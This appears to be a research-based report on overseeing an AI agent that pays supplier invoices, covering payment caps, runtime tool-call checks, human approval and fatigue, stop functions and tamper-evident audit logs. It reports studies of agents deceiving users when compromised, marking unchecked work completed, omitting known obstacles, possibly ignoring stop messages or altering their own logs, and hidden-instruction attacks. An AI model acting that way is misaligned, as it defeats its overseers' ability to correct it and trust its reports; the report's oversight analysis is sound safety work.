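Maximum outlay = (B + r × t) × M

With a burst of 10 payments, a rate of three a minute and a response time of ten minutes, the agent can send 40 payments. These would total $20,000 at the usual $500 each, but $400,000 if each were for $10,000. The company could add a cap of $50,000 on all unapproved payments in any ten-minute period. The agent normally sends about $10,000 in that time, so the cap would reduce the largest possible loss from $400,000 to $50,000 and still leave room for busy periods.

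The cap has to cover all copies of the agent combined, since three copies with separate caps could send $150,000. A thief who collects $5,000 a day would stay far below the cap, so the company also needs the cap on payments to recently changed accounts.

Caps delay proper payments when business is unusually heavy, such as at the end of a month. If a manager raises the cap every time the agent reaches it, the cap no longer limits the agent's payments. Problems with a cap the agent has never reached are harder to notice, because the company cannot tell from experience whether it works. Someone should therefore try to exceed it in a test system.

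#### Knight Capital's missing limit

In 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its trading software did not apply a limit the firm had already set. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in its October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, so on 1 August the missed server started running that function. The function should have stopped once it had filled each customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the old function.

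While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the exchanges and made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not intended to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. The total position reached more than 3,000 times that amount. Employees monitored trading on a screen that did not display the limit or raise an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent employees 97 emails mentioning the fault, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not review them. In their first attempt at a repair, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run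 the old function too and increased the losses.

US law already required better controls. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and fined it $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

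Knight's software was not an AI agent, but the failure did not depend on how intelligent it was. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and employees could not diagnose the fault fast enough. The invoice company would have the same weakness if reaching its $50,000 cap triggered an email but did not stop the payments. Knight's case alone cannot show how often hard limits fail.

### Choosing actions the company can undo

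Caps limit the size of a loss, and the company may also be able to reverse it. Safin and Balta include write staging among their methods for reducing an agent's power. With write staging, the invoice company's agent could prepare transfers during the day and leave them pending until five o'clock. The company could easily cancel a transfer before then, whereas recovering a completed one may require help from the recipient's bank and may not succeed.

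Delay is the main drawback, so it makes sense to reserve longer holds for riskier payments. Suppose 2% of the agent's payments go to recently changed accounts. A two-day hold on those would keep an average of about 40 payments waiting, worth $20,000 in total. Holding every payment for two days would keep $1 million waiting, and some suppliers would withdraw their discounts for prompt payment.

Companies can easily overestimate how much they can undo. A deleted record is recoverable only if there is a working backup that the agent cannot also delete. An email announcing a payment may prompt a supplier to ship goods, and cancelling the transfer will not bring them back. Companies should practise cancelling payments and restoring records before relying on either.

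A hold also achieves nothing if nobody examines the held payments. If the company has held 5,000 payments over a year and never cancelled one, they may all have been correct, or employees may have stopped looking. The company can check whether employees are still looking by adding a few false payments to the queue and seeing whether anyone catches them.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

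Aegis, a system by Yuan and colleagues, enforces rules on an agent's tool calls at runtime. It extracts the text in a call, scans it for signs of risk and checks the call against the deployer's policies.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set before they had any effect. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, checking 1,000 payments would add about eight seconds to the invoice agent's day, so delay is not a serious objection to checks of this kind.

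Blocking all 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it appears. A system that missed 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking 48 in a row. That calculation assumes the 48 are a random sample of the attacks the system will face, but the researchers selected them, and real attackers can study a defence and try something else.

The test also covered different problems from the ones the invoice company worries about most. The attacks fell into seven categories of security risk, including hidden instructions, unauthorised tool use and theft of data. A payment to a thief's account may contain nothing suspicious, only a supplier's name, a plausible amount and an account number. Aegis would stop it only if the company had added its call-back rule as a policy and supplied the last confirmed account number.

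Other systems have performed less well on broader tests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with patterns from its past work. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the hidden-instruction attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs proceed. Its 4.9% error rate is per harmless run, while Aegis's 1.2% is per call, and a run can contain many calls. If each call independently has a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, a run of four calls has a 4.7% chance of at least one. The tests are too different to establish which system is better.

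#### How many alarms are false

Suppose the Aegis figures held for the invoice agent, with one check for each payment. Of the day's 1,000 payments, one breaks a rule and 999 are proper. The check would flag 1.2% of the proper ones, producing about 12 false alarms a day against one real breach. The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the breach rate, d is the share of breaches the check catches, and f is the share of proper actions it flags. If p is 0.001, d is 1 and f is 0.012, only 7.7% of flagged actions are breaches.

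Twelve false alarms a day are manageable. If each takes five minutes to resolve, they take up an hour of staff time, and a dozen suppliers wait a little longer for their money. But the rate is uncertain. Six errors in 500 calls are consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%, or between 4 and 26 false alarms a day. The harmless calls in the test were things like database queries and file reads, so the rate for supplier payments could lie outside that range.

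The number of false alarms also depends on what the company checks. If the agent makes five tool calls for each payment and the software checks them all, the same rate produces about 60 false alarms a day. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* found that many of its false alarms came from calls that only looked something up, so it lets local reads through and checks everything that writes or sends. The invoice company could do the same if it has already restricted what the agent can read.

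As an agent becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be real. If the breach rate falls tenfold and the check stays the same, the company still gets about 12 false alarms a day but has only one real breach every ten days. An employee would dismiss about 120 false alarms for each real one, and might well dismiss the real one too.

Exact rules, like the company's three payment rules, avoid most of this problem. These rules produce almost no false alarms if the facts are correct, so the company can let them block payments automatically. It can use broader scans for suspicious activity to hold payments for a person to review, and set the scans' sensitivity so that they raise no more alarms than its staff can examine properly.

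The company can tell whether this control is deteriorating by tracking how long employees spend on each alarm and by comparing its bank statements with the checking software's records. If the time per alarm falls from five minutes to five seconds, employees have probably stopped investigating. Any payment on a statement without a matching record went out by a route the software does not cover.

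## Placing human approval and the power to stop the system

Fixed rules and caps leave some payments for a person to judge, such as a transfer to an account whose details changed last week. A person can notice problems that no rule covers, but can't stay attentive indefinitely. The company therefore has to choose which of the agent's actions a person sees, and when.

### Four forms of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who use coding agents set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it in real time and review the results. For an agent that is already running, the main choice is among four arrangements.

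| Arrangement | Suits actions that are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Few, slow and hard to undo | Reviewers stop reading the requests |
| Approve selected actions | Mostly harmless, with dangerous ones that a fixed rule can pick out | Nobody sees a breach outside the selection |
| Watch, with power to interrupt | Slower than a person's reactions, and visibly wrong when they go wrong | Someone has to watch constantly |
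| Review afterwards | Reversible and traceable | The harm has already happened |

Watching saves less time than it seems to, because the invoice agent sends a payment about every 30 seconds and a clerk who wanted to check each one would have to watch all day. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said that being able to take over an agent's screen still left them unsure when to look. Watching works better for catching faults that form a pattern, such as ten payments in a row to the same new account.

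The company can also give people time to cancel an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends notifying the user of medium-risk actions and allowing perhaps 30 seconds to cancel them. A clerk who is on the phone would miss that window but would probably catch one that stays open until five o'clock, as it does with write staging.

### The reviewer's load

If a clerk spends 30 seconds on each of the day's 1,000 payments, approving them all takes 8.3 hours, which is more than a full working day even without breaks or time to investigate anything.

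Suppose the clerk approves only payments above $10,000 and payments to recently changed accounts. If a typical day has 10 large payments and 20 to changed accounts (illustrative figures), the clerk reviews 30 payments in 15 minutes. This saves about eight hours, and the clerk can use some of that time to read the 30 requests properly.

The other 970 payments go out without the clerk seeing them. If breaches are spread evenly across payments, the clerk sees only 3% of the breaches. An approved supplier could bill $9,000 for goods that never arrived, and nobody would notice until an audit.

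But the selected payments account for most of the money at risk. Of the company's expected annual loss of $625,000, $500,000 comes from the chance that a thief diverts its payments, which would normally require changing bank details. A clerk who catches 90% of the problems among the selected payments would prevent about $453,000 of losses in an average year. A clerk who reviews all 1,000 payments would have to catch at least 73% of the problems to prevent more.

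*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument by comparing a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. The second could be less safe even though it asks for more checks, because by the 300th harmless request the reviewer may approve a dangerous one out of habit. The paper's results come from modelling, so they don't establish how quickly real reviewers tire.

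Singapore's framework for agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. In addition to checking size and changed accounts, the invoice company might require approval when a supplier suddenly bills ten times its usual amount. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else, including any new kind of action, to a person.

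A company needs to know more than an agent's accuracy to work out how much of the agent's work people should review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The difference in review presumably depends on how easy it is to direct reviewers to each system's errors.

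### How often people catch an agent's errors

A careful approval decision can realistically take thirty seconds. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the individual invoice rows.

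Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
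| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped reviewers but slowed them down. At these speeds, approving 1,000 payments would take 4.5 hours with the first screen and 9.2 hours with the last. The last screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. The statement of the combined effect also depends on software to work it out. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest.

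Because half of the requests were forbidden, the volunteers had much more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one breach in 1,000 payments.

People can also feel sure of work they haven't checked well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

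Knowledge of the work mattered more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason for the invoice company to assign approvals to someone who knows the suppliers.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, planting an occasional false payment in a clerk's queue is a better way to measure the clerk's attention than to improve it.

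A clearer display doesn't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. The final design helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In the first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping basket when there were two. The invoice company's approval screen should therefore take the amount and account number from the payment software, not from the agent's description.

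The results are worse when the agent itself is misleading. In an experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Are You Sure?*).

### How supervision changes with experience

These experiments mostly observed people for an hour or two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers several months of actual use. It draws on complete sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Anthropic used Claude to classify the activity because privacy restrictions prevented its staff from reading the underlying data.

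In late September 2025, only one in 1,000 unattended runs lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat. The median run lasted about 45 seconds.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

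That is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the interruptions caught errors. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing context, and in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

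The increase in automatic approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

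Anthropic acknowledges that its data come from one provider and that its findings about experience come mainly from software work, where people can test the result. A payment to the wrong account has no equivalent test. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, whereas the invoice agent's main job is to make payments that are hard to recover. Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, so they supervised less where mistakes are probably harder to see.

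### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after approving many harmless ones. Of 16 people screened for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Poor user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Reports of damage do not show how often automatic approval goes well.

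Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 broke a rule.

Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research firm, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, which the invoice clerk would reach in 25 minutes. A classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

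Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it run for longer. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Even so, the gap is large. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic checking is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation.

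Human review did better in the independent experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Their volunteers refused 45% of forbidden requests with the simplest screen and 76% with the best one. The tasks were different, and the volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to write code. The invoice company should probably set aside time for approvals instead of letting requests interrupt a clerk's other work.

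It can also use both methods by checking all 1,000 payments automatically and having a person approve the 30 riskiest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds, but people seem to engage more with a plan than with a single request. The clerk could therefore review the day's batch on one screen that shows the total, the largest payments and every changed account.

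Standing permissions are safer when they are narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a version of "Always Allow" that applied only within a stated boundary, and people chose it 3.5 times as often as the unlimited version. The clerk might permanently allow payments of up to $500 to one supplier's confirmed account.

### Should approval be compulsory?

One side in this dispute wants a responsible person to approve each consequential step. That person can refuse the action, and the company cannot later claim nobody decided to take it. Singapore's framework is close to this position in calling for organisations to define checkpoints for human approval.

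Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because few actions are consequential. For the invoice company, approving each consequential step means about 30 approvals a day, while approving every action means 1,000. The evidence on fatigue is a strong argument against requiring 1,000 approvals but a much weaker one against requiring 30, especially when one of the 30 is for an unrecoverable $200,000 payment. Reviewers miss many errors even in good conditions, though, so the company should back their approval with a hard limit.

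Approval can also shift blame to the wrong person. If a clerk spends ten seconds on the day's 600th payment and it goes to a thief, the company can blame the clerk for approving it, even though the company set the workload. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. A useful requirement would cover the quality of the review, measured by, for example, how many requests each reviewer handles and how many planted errors they catch. Regulators would find this harder to check than a signature, but a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer catches errors.

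#### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight but generally leaves its form open. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes an agent that pays suppliers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

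- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify what the deployer should do. The article's rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, comes closest to compulsory approval. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

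Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still trusted code that passed them. A provider that relies on a warning would struggle to show that its oversight is effective.

### Building a stop function that works

A stop function has to work even if the agent doesn't comply, so it belongs in the payment software or the connection to the bank, where the agent cannot change it. Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends this separation. If an employee could only message the agent to stop, the agent might ignore the message or finish its queue first.

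Anyone in the accounts department should be able to stop the agent. A mistaken ten-minute stop delays about 20 payments worth $10,000, which is usually a minor inconvenience. Restarting is riskier, so the company could require the head of accounts and a second employee to agree that they have found the fault. If the agent runs at night, someone with the power to stop it has to be on call.

The company also needs responses short of a full stop. It could slow the agent down, hold payments to one supplier or suspend one copy of it. Employees may act sooner if they don't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping every payment.

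Some transactions will be half finished when the agent stops. The payment software can keep unsent transfers pending, but transfers that the bank has received and not yet confirmed are harder to handle. If the agent resends one after the restart, single-use authorisations prevent a double payment, but if the agent assumes the transfer succeeded, the supplier may not be paid. The software should therefore list unconfirmed transfers for an employee to check with the bank.

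What counts as a safe state depends on the task. An agent moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete if it stopped immediately. It might need to finish the current batch or undo it, and its designers have to decide which in advance.

The company must also decide which other agents continue. The agent that reads scanned invoices can keep working, because it cannot pay anyone. Other copies of the payment agent should stop if they share the model or instructions that caused the fault. Work that the payment agent has already passed on is easy to overlook. After an employee has stopped the transfers, another agent might still email suppliers that their money is on its way. The stop should therefore cancel any authority the payment agent has delegated and any scheduled job that would restart the agent.

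The company can test all this in a copy of the system at month-end volumes, without warning the employee on duty. A tester introduces a fault and records when someone notices it, when someone triggers the stop and when the last payment leaves. If payments take 25 minutes to stop instead of the expected ten, about 50 payments worth $25,000 go out at the normal rate, so the company needs a faster response or tighter caps. The test should also confirm that every payment has a known status and that restarting the agent doesn't send any payment twice. Employees should practise the repair and restart too, because Knight Capital's first attempted repair increased its losses. The company should repeat the test whenever the agent or the payment software changes.

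## Keeping records that an audit can rely on

A company can test a stop function properly only if its systems record the status of every payment, and an audit depends on the same records. Suppose a supplier complains in March that a $12,000 payment from October never arrived. By then the invoice agent has made about 100,000 more payments. The clerk who checked the October payment may have left, and the developer may have replaced the model, so the auditor has to work with whatever records the company's systems kept.

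### The five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues derive their conditions for auditability from what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict. The auditor must identify the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible and what protects the evidence. Each of these five parts depends on a separate condition, so a system can meet four conditions and still leave the auditor unable to reach a sound verdict.

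| Condition | The auditor's question | How the invoice company could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log shows a call to the payment tool, but not the amount or account |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The log leaves out a blocked first attempt |
| Checkable rules | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The log identifies the payment tool, but not the agent that called it |
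| Intact evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit old entries |

A log can list every action and still lack most of the facts an auditor needs. If an auditor needs five facts to reconstruct each payment, a log that lists all 1,000 of a day's payments but records only one of those facts for each has 100% coverage of actions and 20% fidelity. Nian and colleagues measure both. For the whole run, they also measure the share of phases the log covers and the amount of activity in the phases it misses, because a log that covers 90% of phases may have missed one step or a thousand.

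If a log contains no approval phase, the auditor also cannot tell whether nobody approved the payment or nobody recorded the approval. Software could write a marker at the start and end of each phase, but Nian and colleagues still regard this as an open problem.

An auditor can usually trace responsibility for a payment by following the delegation chain from the tool that sent the money to the person who authorised the work. But the chain is not always enough. If one agent misreads an invoice and a second agent pays the wrong amount, the auditor also needs to know that the first agent's output influenced the payment.

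Under the formal definition, a deployer sets a minimum score for each condition, and a run is auditable if it meets every minimum. Nian and colleagues don't say how high the minimums should be. A deployer could set them low and call almost any agent auditable, so a buyer should ask for the scores.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

When an auditor checks a rule against a log, there are three possible results. The action complied, it broke the rule, or the log does not contain enough information to decide. The third result does not depend on how much the company logged. Let F be the set of facts a rule requires, and R the set of facts recorded anywhere in the relevant entries. The auditor can decide the rule from the log only if:

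F ⊆ R

In words, every required fact must appear in the log. If even one fact is in F but not in R, the condition is false and the rule is undecidable. Adding more entries helps only if one of them contains the missing fact. Nian and colleagues accept that this is not a deep result, but in practice it means that whoever designs the log decides which rules an auditor will be able to check, possibly months before the agent makes its first payment.

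Here is an illustrative record of the $12,000 payment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 14:32 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 2, version 3.1 |
| Authority | Head of accounts → invoice agent → payment tool |
| Invoice | Number 2291; no earlier payments |
| Supplier | Number 318; on the approved list at 14:32 |
| Amount | $12,000 |
| Account | Ends in 4417; the previous account ended in 9032 |
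| Approval | Manager 7, at 10:12, for this supplier, account and amount |
| Call-back | Clerk 12, at 9:40, on the number held since 2023; supplier confirmed 4417 |
| Result | Bank completed the transfer at 14:32, reference 88105 |

According to this record, the payment complied with all three of the company's rules. Without the call-back row, the auditor could still confirm that the supplier was on the list and that a manager approved the amount. But the third rule required a call because the account had changed, and the auditor could not tell from the record whether anyone made one.

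Two of the three rules are still decidable, which gives a score of 67% on the measure Nian and colleagues use. That average weights all rules equally, but the undecidable one here protects the company from a $5 million diversion, so 67% is much worse than it sounds.

The missing field affects only payments to changed accounts, because an unchanged account needs no call. Payments to changed accounts are also the ones a thief is most likely to have redirected. If 20 of each day's 1,000 payments go to changed accounts, the auditor would be unable to clear 5,000 of the 250,000 payments logged in a year of 250 working days.

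If the log has no field for a fact needed to check a rule, the company cannot add it afterwards. A telephone bill might show that someone called the supplier, but not which account number the supplier confirmed. Before deployment, the company should go through each rule, list the facts needed to check it and make sure the log has a field for each. It should also record "no call made" instead of leaving the field blank.

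This method works only for rules that software can check exactly. Even a log that contains every detail of an email may not show whether the email disclosed something that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues leave other rules to future research.

### Making later changes detectable

Someone who sent money to the wrong account has a reason to edit the record. Systems that protect against this use hashes, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

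Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they reveal tampering. The lowest rank is an ordinary database, where someone can change an entry without leaving a sign. The other three are:

| Type of record | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | The storage system accepts new entries but does not delete or reorder old ones | Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal an edit |
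| Hash-chained | Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it | Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash |
| Signed | The recording software also signs entries with a secret key | Someone who steals the key can forge entries |

Three entries are enough to show how a chain works. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
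|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk confirms account 4417 by phone | None | a31f |
| 2 | Manager approves $12,000 to account 4417 | a31f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Agent pays $12,000 to account 4417 | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose someone changes the account number in entry 1, which changes the entry's hash from a31f to 58d4. Entry 2 still contains a31f, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. The person could replace a31f with 58d4, but that would change the hash of entry 2 and break its link with entry 3. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry.

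A person who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute the hashes, and the new chain will pass the check. Signatures prevent this if the culprit does not have the signing key. The company can also give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant, each evening. A rewritten log would not match the hash the accountant holds.

The end of a chain is a weak point because if someone deletes the last entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, therefore recommends that every session end with an entry containing the number of entries and a combined hash, and that the company store that hash in a separate system.

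A signature added to an old log can show that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, but someone may have changed it before then.

Even a signed chain does not prove that its entries are true or that the log is complete. If a clerk records a call that never took place, the chain will preserve the false entry. An employee who logs in to the bank directly can send a payment that never enters the chain, and every hash will still match.

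Hash-chained logs need fairly little computing power and storage. Aegis, the runtime checking system described earlier, already produces signed, hash-chained records. Khan and Kumar K S built a hash-chained log of 42,398 events from their 45 sessions with coding agents. A laptop checked the whole chain in about a third of a second and detected a deliberate change to one entry. The log took up 15.2 MB, a fifth of the size of the original transcripts, partly because it left out the content of messages and files.

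### Checking the agent's account against outside systems

An unaltered log may still contain an agent's mistaken claims. Khan and Kumar K S found 322 items that coding agents marked as completed after editing files. In 186 of them (57.8%), no person or tool had independently checked the work between the last edit and the claim of completion. Much of that work may have been correct, but marking it "completed" was not evidence that it was.

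They also found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that treated each request as a result would have listed all 40 as done. If the invoice agent's payments failed at the same rate, such a log would show about 11 suppliers a day as paid when no money had left the bank. The data come from one developer's workstation, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but a payment record still needs to include both the request and its result.

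The best source for each fact is the system closest to it. Payment software can record the amount and account, the approval screen can record what the manager saw, and the telephone system can record the call. The bank can confirm that the transfer was completed but may be unable to confirm that account 4417 belongs to the supplier, so the auditor may have to ask the supplier.

The auditor should match payments in the log and the bank statement one by one, not just compare totals. If one of 1,000 logged payments fails and an unlogged one goes out, both records will still list 1,000 payments.

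The same principle applies to whoever writes the log. Sharif allows agents with weak identification to record their own actions, but warns that they could omit or alter entries without anyone outside noticing. For agents with stronger identification, a separate component such as a gateway should record the actions and sign the entries with its own key. The invoice company's payment software could do this, since every authorised transfer passes through it.

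An independent recorder is not necessarily impartial. The company owns both the agent and the payment software, and it may want to hide a breach from a supplier or an insurer. The supplier therefore needs some evidence from outside the company, such as the bank's records or a hash that the accountant received on the day.

### What written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends recording this reasoning where feasible, along with the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs. Reasoning records can save an auditor a lot of time. If the invoice agent wrote that it trusted new bank details because they came from the supplier's usual email address, the auditor would know which assumption to examine.

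The agent's reasoning comes from the same model that is being audited, so if the agent wrote that a clerk had confirmed the changed account, the auditor would still need the record of the call. The lack of a mention is even weaker evidence, because an agent that never mentioned the change may have missed it, or may have noticed it and written nothing.

A newer model may also report its work less completely. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent's descriptions of itself will become more reliable as it becomes more capable, though the result does not directly show whether the model's written reasoning matches the causes of its actions.

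An auditor can use the agent's reasoning to find leads and help explain a breach. But the verdict on whether the agent complied should stand even if someone deleted all of that reasoning. Compliance with the call-back rule depends on whether a clerk made the call, whatever the agent believed.

### How prepared current projects are

Nian and colleagues looked for signs of auditability in six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner, Agent Audit, reads a project's code without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

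The scan looked for security faults, not auditability, on the theory that a system with weak security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible for some faults. For example, if anyone can impersonate an agent, its log cannot establish who acted. But a project could check every input without keeping a log, or log unsafe actions thoroughly.

The number of real faults is also uncertain. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings and then classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. If the same share of the 617 findings were false, only about 59 would remain. The true share may be very different, since the scanner put 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier.

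Nian and colleagues also compared 11 earlier proposals and systems with their five conditions. None met all five, and the most neglected conditions were intact evidence and coverage of the whole run. The team itself designed the conditions, assigned the scores, and developed the scanner and other tools behind its evidence. It has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

Their most immediately useful proposal is the Auditability Card, a short disclosure that developers could publish with an agent. It asks:

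- which actions the system records;
- which phases of a run it covers;
- which rules an auditor can check from the record;
- how much of the chain of responsibility it preserves;
- what protects the record from changes;
- what happens if logs are missing.

According to its sample card, Aegis records only part of the delegation chain and cannot recover missing logs. A buyer would learn more from these two disclosures than from a general statement that the product supports auditing. The card is still the developer's own account, so the buyer should ask to see the full record of one real task.

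### When the logs are missing

Records often disappear when work passes between organisations. An agent's answer may end up in an email or support ticket with no record of which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the right keys can use the patterns to estimate which agent wrote each part of a text.

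In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a separate test where the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy in attributing agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods reached no more than 4.2%, but accuracy below 25% is far too low to establish responsibility for a loss.

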